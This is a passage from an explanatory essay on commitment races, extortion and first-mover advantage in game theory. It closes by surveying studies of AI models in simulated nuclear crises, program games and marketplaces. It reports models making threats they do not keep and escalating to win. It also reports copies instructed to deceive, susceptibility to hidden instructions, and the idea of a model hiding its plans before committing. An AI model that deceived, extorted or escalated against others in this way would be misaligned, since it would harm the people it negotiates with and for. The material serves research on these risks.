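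The proofs also assume that the players submit their programs independently. Someone who can announce a commitment first may be able to influence what others commit to, including whether they agree to renegotiate. The Center's unpublished work found that its main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitment, but the Center still lists the question as open. It is also unsure about the assumption that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. An agent afraid of being exploited might avoid reading its opponent's program in detail and check only whether the program accepts safe Pareto improvements. The agent could then demand more from every opponent whose program does.

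### Proving what an agent would have done

Participation independence requires an agent to prove how it would have acted in a situation that never arises. A driver with brakes has to show that it would have gone Straight just as often against someone who refused them. If the driver is a short program, the other side can check this by running it against an imaginary opponent without brakes. Checking is much harder if the driver has spent months planning and knew about the brakes throughout, because that knowledge may have influenced its demands in ways nobody can trace.

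The difficulty makes it harder to persuade a confident agent to take part when it stays out for fear that its opponent will demand more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that the opponent can promise not to demand more, but has to make the promise credible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that other players or an outside observer can check by watching the game. Such checks can show whether the players did what the token game required, but not how they would have played without it.

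Surrogate goals might avoid the problem. The Center suggests that if an agent gives its AI a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side may only have to verify the AI's goals. An AI that cares as much about the worthless file as about the real records has no reason to bargain more recklessly when the file is at stake. But this probably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before any other bargaining commitment. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that only the file will be at risk, can ask for more at less risk to itself. An agent that hurries to commit to a demand may therefore lose the chance to make a later conflict less damaging.

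## Who gains when one agent is more capable than the other?

If both drivers improve equally at committing, neither becomes more likely to lead, so each can expect at most 2, the average of 3 and 1. If only one driver improves, that driver's payoff could move anywhere between 1 and 3. It rises if the improvement makes the other driver adapt, and falls if the improved driver adapts instead.

### Slow evolution as a commitment

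Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species help each other but each would prefer the other to do more of the work, the slower-evolving species can get the larger share of the benefits. In their view, slow evolution keeps a species from changing its behavior quickly, which lets it commit to a threat. Biologists often expect faster evolution to help a species instead, because parasites and their hosts have to keep up with each other.

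*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes a model in which members of two species meet in pairs and each is either generous or selfish. If both are generous, each gets 1.5. If only one is generous, that one gets 1 and the selfish one gets 2. If both are selfish, neither gets anything. This is a game of Chicken, where being generous corresponds to swerving.

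Within each species in the model, the behaviour that currently earns more becomes more common without any planning, and it spreads faster in a species that evolves faster. Eventually one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. If they evolve at the same rate, half of the possible starting mixes lead to each outcome. If one evolves eight times more slowly, most starting mixes lead to the outcome that favours it.

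Applying the model to two populations of drivers, with the payoffs used here, shows why. A driver does better by swerving than by going Straight if fewer than 90% of the other population swerve. Suppose one population adapts so fast that the other barely changes in the meantime. If fewer than 90% of the slow drivers swerve at the start, the fast drivers all learn to swerve, and the slow drivers can then safely go Straight. The slow population therefore gets its preferred outcome from 90% of starting mixes. If it adapts only eight times more slowly, that share falls to about 77%.

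Being slow helps here because a crash is so bad. If each driver got 0.5 when both went Straight, swerving would be the better choice only if fewer than a third of the other population swerved, and a very slow population would reach its preferred outcome from only a third of starting mixes. Speed would make no difference with the automatic brakes from the previous section, which make a crash worth 0. Gokhale and Traulsen found a similar reversal when 20 individuals interact at once. One generous individual can then produce the benefit for everyone, so being selfish is less risky and the faster species usually wins.

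The advantage may also be temporary. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) adds rare mutations, which occasionally move the populations from one outcome to the other, so the starting mix eventually stops mattering. In games like Chicken, a longer generation time is then no longer an advantage, and a population that evolves more slowly because of weaker selection does worse than the other in the long run.

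Having less at stake can also make one side slow to adapt. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models academic authorship. In the model, junior researchers have less at stake in a collaboration than senior ones, so they keep their preferred convention for longer. This can lead a whole field to list authors by contribution, as the junior researchers want.

If the gap in speed is large enough, the slower side is in the same position as a leader. In *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, Damore and Gore modelled hosts whose symbionts (the smaller organisms living with them) evolve much faster, and found the same result as if the host had moved first. This benefits the host when the two species help each other and harms it when they are enemies, just as committing to heads harms a player in matching pennies.

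### Choosing how often to update

When people try to influence a company's algorithm, the company can decide who leads by changing how often it updates the algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, so the company leads. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers spend most of the week facing a filter that has already adapted to their latest emails. They then do best by choosing emails with the filter's reaction in mind, which makes them the leaders.

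Some ride-sharing drivers have used a similar tactic. They log off together until the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, then log back on. This is worthwhile because the algorithm responds quickly.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that the slower side can expect the leader's outcome in the long run. Their theorem requires a large gap in speed, so that the faster side can get close to its best response before the slower side changes anything. It also assumes that each side has a single best response to whatever the other does, and that the people facing the company's algorithm learn to do about as well, on average, as they would have with their best fixed choice. For the company to lead, its loss also has to be a convex function of its choice, so that a gradual search can't get stuck at a poor one.

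When a company predicts an outcome from data that people can manipulate, both sides may prefer that the people move first. Suppose people can shift their data by up to 2 units to improve their predicted scores. If the company moves first, people shift their data by the full 2 units because this can no longer affect the algorithm. The company expects this and gives the data little weight. If the people move first, they stop at 1 unit because they know that shifting the data further would make the company trust it less. With simple values for the other quantities, the company's loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25 when the people move first, and the people's gain in predicted score rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

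In this model, only the company can choose its pace. If both sides could, and each wanted to lead, as in Chicken, each would try to be slower than the other. If two drivers both stopped updating while going Straight, they would crash every time they met.

### Playing against a learner

An agent that understands its opponent can deliberately take the position that a slow species has by accident. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game that two players repeat many times. One is a no-regret learner, which adjusts its play so that, in the long run, repeating any single choice throughout would not have earned it noticeably more on average. The paper calls the other the optimiser.

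An optimiser playing repeatedly against a no-regret learner can provably get an average payoff as close as it likes to what a leader would get, whichever no-regret method the learner uses. The optimiser plays the leader's best strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other response lowers the learner's payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose it in only a small fraction of rounds.

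The theorem assumes that the players have a finite number of options, that the game never changes, and that later rounds count as much as earlier ones. It also assumes that the learner has no redundant options. An option is redundant if some other option or mixture of options always does at least as well.

The optimiser can take many rounds to benefit. In Chicken, it goes Straight every time until the learner swerves. Each crash gives the optimiser 11 less than leading would, and each round as leader gives it only 1.1 more than the symmetric equilibrium, so it needs ten rounds to make up for each crash. If the learner takes 20 crashes to learn, the optimiser gains overall only if they play more than 200 rounds.

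*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that the optimiser can secure the leader's payoff without ever changing its strategy. In Chicken, a car that could not turn would do just as well. But in some other games, an optimiser that knows how the learner learns can get more than the leader's payoff. Deng and colleagues give this example, in which the optimiser picks the row.

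| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The most a leader can get here is 0, which it gets by playing Top and Bottom equally often. But suppose the learner always picks the option that would have earned the most so far, as many common methods roughly do. The optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left, which is slightly ahead. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left soon loses its small lead, but Middle did so badly in the first half that it needs the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right, which gives the optimiser 2 per round in the second half, or an average of 1 per round over the whole game.

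A better learner can prevent this. For each choice it has made, it checks whether a different choice would have been better in those same rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser can't get more than the leader's payoff against such a learner, or against any no-regret learner with only two options. The optimiser can still get the leader's payoff, so a better learner limits the exploitation but doesn't stop the optimiser from leading.

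The optimiser has a weaker guarantee when it faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimiser gets less than the leader's payoff, because the learners' choices can become correlated.

The learner in these theorems doesn't take into account why the optimiser behaves as it does. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) considers two strategic players and finds that one who starts with less knowledge of the game can't always overcome that disadvantage by playing. Earlier results had suggested that an uninformed player could always learn enough to get the leader's payoff. According to the paper, those results depend heavily on at least one player not being rational.

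Learning about an opponent is difficult because a player's attempts to learn are also moves in the game. Suppose a driver doesn't know how much the opponent fears a crash and tests this by going Straight a few times. An opponent who understands the test has a reason to go Straight too, even if a crash would be terrible for it, because swerving would reveal its fear.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

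A player can also exploit a learner by following a rule that depends on what the learner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 1 if both defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose Alice cooperates five times in seven after Bob cooperates, and never after he defects.

If Bob cooperates in a share q of the rounds, Alice cooperates in 5q/7 of them. Bob's average payoff is 1 − q + 2(5q/7), or 1 + 3q/7, and Alice's is 1 + 9q/7. Bob earns more by cooperating more, but Alice's payoff rises three times as fast. If he learns to cooperate every time, she gets 2.29 and he gets 1.43, whereas each would get 2 if both always cooperated.

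William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies of this kind in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that either player in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can impose a fixed linear relationship between the two average payoffs, using a rule based only on the previous round. The relationship holds whatever the other player does, but it favours the extortioner only if the other player finds it worthwhile to cooperate.

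Once Bob understands what Alice is doing, he can refuse to cooperate, in which case he loses 0.43 per round and she loses 1.29. Press and Dyson concluded that extortion works against a player who merely adapts, but that two players who understand each other are effectively playing an ultimatum game. Alice proposes to take three quarters of the gains from cooperation, and Bob can accept or leave them both with 1 per round.

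Bob could answer with a policy like Yudkowsky's by cooperating in just under seven rounds out of nine. Alice would then average just under the 2 she would get from fair cooperation, so extortion would gain her nothing, and Bob would average about 1.33. This policy deters Alice only if she can still change her rule. If both players are extortioners, neither cooperates after the other defects, so they soon stop cooperating and get 1 each.

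Extortion also links these results to the Red King effect. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) studies a slow-evolving host with fast-evolving symbionts. Suppose that a unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4. The host does best by returning slightly more than a quarter of the help it receives. The symbionts then gain slightly by helping as much as they can, so the host gets about 3.75 and each symbiont gets barely more than zero. If both sides helped fully, each would get 3.

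In Frean and Abraham's simulations, the symbionts went through 25 generations each time one of the 100 hosts was replaced. The symbionts ended up earning less than a tenth as much as the hosts. This result depended on each host responding to individual symbionts. When hosts responded only to their symbionts' average behaviour, cooperation collapsed, because a symbiont that stopped helping lost almost nothing. Frean and Abraham expect real hosts to be less miserly, partly because some symbionts can leave.

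*The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about Press and Dyson's strategies. Extortioners can't take over a single large population, where they would keep meeting each other. But when members of two populations play against each other, extortion can emerge in the population that evolves more slowly.

People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones if the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing against a computer. After a period of learning, participants cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given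 them.

Participants knew the opponent was a program, which probably matters because punishing a program can't teach it to be fair. Human extortioners may be easier to discourage, but *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that they kept extorting when the more competitive player received a bonus. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that the other player can use to make fairness more profitable than extortion for an extortioner who is willing to adapt.

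### What is worth being stubborn about?

The slow species and the optimiser both gain because their behaviour is fixed from the other side's point of view. But fixed behaviour helps only if it is the right behaviour, so knowledge of the game matters. In the output example from the first section, suppose one firm cannot change its output and the other makes its best response.

| Fixed firm makes | Other firm makes | Fixed firm earns | Other firm earns |
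|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A firm committed at random to one of these five levels would earn 14 on average, less than the 16 it would earn if both firms chose at once. A firm that understands the game commits to 6 and earns 18. Understanding the game would help much less in Chicken, where a leader should obviously go Straight.

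A reader of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races argued that an agent gives up less by making commitments if it can predict their consequences well. The reader concluded that the race is one of understanding, and that more powerful agents will usually win it. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that more knowledge always means more power, because a well-informed agent that considers only consequences will give in to an ignorant agent's commitment. The AI in Slepnev's number game loses in much the same way.

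The better-informed agent can lead only if it shows that it won't adapt, even though it could. A slow species doesn't have to show this, because it can't adapt quickly even when that would help.

A capable agent may also gain nothing by standing firm if its opponent learns too slowly. Suppose a slow driver goes Straight out of habit and needs 100 crashes to learn to swerve. A fast driver who meets this driver repeatedly can give way every time for a payoff of 1, or go Straight every time and get −8 for the first 100 rounds and 3 after that. Going Straight is better only if they meet more than 550 times. Speed therefore doesn't help in a short series of encounters with a slow opponent, just as thinking faster doesn't help drivers avoid a collision if verification takes as long as before.

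If both drivers are optimisers, neither can count on the other to learn. Each may go Straight and wait for the other to adapt, in which case they will crash every round until one gives up. Standing firm helps when only one driver has become more capable, because the other adapts to it. When both become more capable, that advantage can disappear.

### Does raw power matter more than bargaining?

Another reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than skill in making threats. A victim won't make a concession that would hurt it more than the blackmailer could. A weak agent can do little harm to a much stronger one, so it can't demand much, and the stronger agent may need little that the weak one could give it.

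For example, suppose one of the drivers in Chicken is in a truck, and a crash would leave that driver with 1.5 instead of −8. Swerving for an oncoming car would leave the truck driver with only 1, so the truck driver goes Straight even if the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. The other driver foresees this and swerves. The truck driver gets 3 without committing, so the gain from committing is zero.

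The reader concluded that blackmail matters only if the two sides are about equally strong or if destroying things is much easier than creating them, and considered both unlikely. The main exception would be acausal trade between universes, but the reader doubted that such trade is real.

Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is very useful, and perhaps generally more desirable than bargaining power. One AI might also gain such a large lead on Earth that bargaining there hardly mattered. But agents that are able to make commitments can still make them, and they still face pressure to do so early, while they know little. Even an AI that dominated the Earth might have to bargain acausally with agents elsewhere.

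A weaker agent may still be able to make a stronger one back down when destruction is easy. The slave owner on Parfit's island needed only a bomb, and a country with a small economy can threaten a much richer one with nuclear weapons. If the other driver's car carried enough explosives to lower the truck driver's payoff from a crash back to −8, the truck driver would again have to swerve for a car without a steering wheel. Greater strength would then protect the truck driver only if it let them remove the explosives before the other driver could commit.

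## What do tests of current AI systems show?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily threaten each other in simulated crises but rarely give in to threats. When they shop on behalf of customers, they usually buy from the first seller to make an offer, though this has little to do with commitment. Stronger models are better at predicting what a program will do, but there is less evidence that they are better at predicting each other.

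### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both models announced a move and then simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The choice didn't have to match the announcement.

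The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27%. If followers in Chicken swerved only 27% of the time, a leader who had thrown out the steering wheel would average a payoff of about −5. To tell how much the threats achieved, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

The models could back out of these threats, so the threats weren't commitments. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to follow through, so its opponents learned to discount what it said. Claude made only 34 and kept its actions closer to its threats, but its opponents still de-escalated only 29% of the time. Credibility may not have helped, though 34 threats are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

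Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest option the models chose, returning to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation hard to learn, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

The instructions may also explain some of this. In one scenario, the models' allies would desert them if they backed down, and in another, hesitating meant annihilation. A driver who expects to lose more by swerving than by crashing is right to go Straight, so the games don't show that these models would refuse to yield in ordinary Chicken.

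Payne also reports a modest first-mover advantage. The side playing the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but a side with an even chance in each game would win at least that many 41% of the time. The aggressor also didn't move first, and the two sides had different military strengths, so this result is weak evidence about the value of committing first.

### Models that write programs for each other

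A program can bind a model in a way that an announcement can't. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs to play for them, and each program could read the other's code, as in Tennenholtz's program games. All the players were copies of the model Kimi K2. They played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins meant for the other. After each game, both players could study the opponent's last program and write a new one, for ten games in all.

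The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game. After that, the models relied more on what had happened earlier, and more than nine in ten of their new programs showed a reaction to the opponent's previous one. The researchers had told some copies to deceive their opponents where this would help, but these copies did not earn much more than their opponents.

One of the deceptive copies wrote a program for the coin game that predicted a greedy opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. A Stackelberg leader makes the same calculation. But both players submitted their programs at the same time, so neither was the leader. A player could have tried to lead by submitting the same program every time and waiting for the other to adapt, as the slow species did in the Red King effect. An experiment could test this by fixing one player's program and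 letting the other player revise theirs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, players told only to maximise their payoff came to dominate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive players could dominate, depending on the starting mix. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the use of readable programs to a game in which agents forage for food.

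### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error and are not language models. In each round, every agent proposes its next move, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they have to carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely.

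Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, the agents earned more than agents trained by several other methods, including one that let agents sign contracts to pay each other. Part of the improvement came from teaching each agent to consider how its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit.

If the procedure were used in Chicken, drivers who fail to agree might expect 1.9 each, as in the symmetric equilibrium. A driver who proposes to swerve would then refuse to commit if the other proposes to go Straight, because that plan gives the swerving driver only 1. If both propose to swerve, both will commit and get 2. Neither can gain by proposing Straight instead, since the other would decline. The procedure therefore removes the first-mover advantage, but only because no agent can bind itself alone.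 An agent with some other way to commit could still bind itself to going Straight before the first proposal.

### Why the first offer wins

Among AI agents that buy and sell, making the first offer can be very valuable. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers and others represented businesses. Every model they tested chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. The models rarely chose the third offer. The researchers estimate that responding first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to get the sale.

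The advantage of moving first here doesn't come from commitment. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 and another is about to offer the same meal for $10. The first restaurant hasn't bound itself to anything, and the customer can save $2 by waiting. Bansal and colleagues think the agents accept the first offer that is good enough, without comparing it with others. The advantage would disappear if the agents learned to compare offers. By contrast, a driver facing a car with no steering wheel gains nothing by waiting, and understanding the situation better gives that driver a clearer reason to swerve.

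The result is more like high-frequency trading, where the fastest trader takes an opportunity before anyone else can. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market might invest in responding faster instead of improving what they sell.

Newer models weren't clearly less likely to take the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o both took it every time in some conditions, while GPT-4.1 took it 60% of the time when hiring contractors. Sonnet 4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting manipulation, such as fake awards, scare stories about competitors and instructions hidden in a business's description. A model can therefore get better at resisting manipulation without becoming less likely to favor whoever acts first.

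### Do stronger models predict better?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well 12 models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave the models code for 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string so that the models couldn't use the names as clues. The table compares models from the same families, all reasoning step by step.

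| Model | Correct on original code | Correct on scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, small | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, large | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The larger models did better in both families, and the difference was greater when the code was scrambled. All the models were worse at predicting programs that made random choices.

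As a rough application to Chicken, we can treat accuracy on scrambled code as the chance that a driver detects the other's commitment. As explained in the section on prediction, a driver who is known to go Straight unless they detect a commitment can make the other driver swerve if the chance of detection is below about 82%. A driver as accurate as GPT-4.1 Mini could therefore still get 3 this way. Against a driver as accurate as GPT-4.1, the other driver would do better to commit, so the stronger model loses an advantage because it reads code better.

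Predicting another model is harder than predicting a short program. In Payne's games, the models forecast each other's moves on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The better forecasters also won more often. Each model played 12 games against the others, and Claude won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. But with only three models, which differed in many other ways, we can't tell whether better forecasts caused the extra wins.

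Good average accuracy also didn't protect Claude when an opponent's behavior changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive as the deadline approached and won six out of eight, including all three against Claude. In one of these, GPT-5.2 didn't carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast restraint.

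A model may also predict an opponent's move correctly but fail to use the prediction. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, cite earlier experiments in which models recognised an opponent's pattern but didn't immediately act on it. Asking the models to state their prediction before choosing a move improved their scores. A follower like this could foresee a commitment and still crash because it failed to yield.

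### Predicting a similar mind

Models may find it easier to predict opponents that reason as they do. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that models cooperated with copies of themselves because they inferred that a copy would choose as they did. The models cooperated just as much with strangers whose choices seemed as closely linked to their own.

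In Chicken, two drivers who are certain to make the same choice should both swerve, because they get 2 each if both swerve and −8 each if both go Straight. But a driver who wrongly assumes a stranger will make the same choice will swerve while the stranger goes Straight. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies prediction between agents that influence each other without communicating. Commenting on related work, Chan warns that a model that simply expects others to reason similarly and cooperate may be exploited, and sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

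People can also predict models' behaviour to some extent. MATS, a research training programme, describes a method for predicting how a model will behave in new scenarios after observing it in five to ten others. On average, the predictions account for about half of the variation in behaviour. This could help someone judge which models are likely to yield, but it is far less accurate than the perfect prediction in Slepnev's number game.

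Training a model to match human preferences can make it worse at predicting what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version with this extra training, on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other games played over several rounds. The base model was the better predictor in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the further-trained version. The further-trained versions predicted better in settings where people were more likely to behave as standard theory or social norms would suggest. A model trained to be a better assistant might therefore misjudge how often a human opponent will refuse an offer out of spite.

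### How easy are models to read?

A program may be easy to read even if the model that wrote it is hard to predict. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude mostly did what it had announced when little was at stake, but its more aggressive moves usually went beyond its announcements. The code tests suggest that stronger models are better at reading a finished program.

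This combination would help an agent that wants to commit first, because such an agent gains most when its opponent sees the finished commitment but not the intention behind it. A model could get this advantage by hiding its plans and then publishing a binding program. However, the players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment saw each other's exact code, which may not be possible outside an experiment.

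### Tests for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make or recommend commitments that would rule out later adopting a safe Pareto improvement, such as settling a dispute with a simulated war. This test will include cases where a user asks for such a commitment. The center also plans to test whether models commit in a high-stakes situation without first seeking relevant information, even though they have the time and tools to do so. A model that failed this second test would be acting much as Kokotajlo fears, except that it would be under no pressure to hurry.

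The Center has a preliminary example. It plans to move from simple conversations to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulations, including Payne's. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it isn't sure how well results from today's models will apply to future ones. It is cautious about training models to avoid commitments in general, because this could delay useful ones.

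### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these studies varies both how capable the models are and which of them commits first. An experiment could do so using the game of Chicken, with weaker and stronger models from the same family playing each other in both roles. The researchers would randomize whether neither, one or both models could commit, and whether the other model saw the commitment, saw a report of it that was sometimes wrong, or saw nothing. Software would enforce every commitment, so that a model couldn't bluff.

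The researchers would have to check that the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Pham and colleagues did this for a game in which companies race to develop AI, and found that models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of play or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or changing the labels they used to answer, could also change their later choices. An experiment on Chicken should therefore use several neutral descriptions of the game and swap the labels at random, especially since the standard version will be in the models' training data.

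The researchers would also need to measure what the models earn when they choose simultaneously, because they may not play the equilibrium. If each went Straight 30% of the time, for example, they would average 1.1 instead of 1.9, and a leader who got 3 would gain 1.9 by committing. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separately tests two abilities that matter here, working out the right odds in a version of matching pennies and following given odds when there is no opponent.

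The experiment would mainly measure how often followers refuse to yield. It should be able to detect changes around a refusal rate of 10%, where committing stops benefiting the leader. Distinguishing a 5% refusal rate from a 15% rate would take about 140 independent games for each type of follower. The gain from committing would grow with followers' capability if stronger followers refused less often, and shrink if they refused more often, possibly until a leader did worse than if it had never committed.

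The researchers would count collisions in games where both drivers can commit. Racing becomes worse than having no commitments once the collision rate reaches 1%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate was below that, they would need about 300 games without a crash.

Tests should also include a game in which openly committing to one choice is a mistake, such as matching pennies. A model that commits in both that game and Chicken may just tend to move first, but one that commits only in Chicken is probably responding to whether commitment helps.
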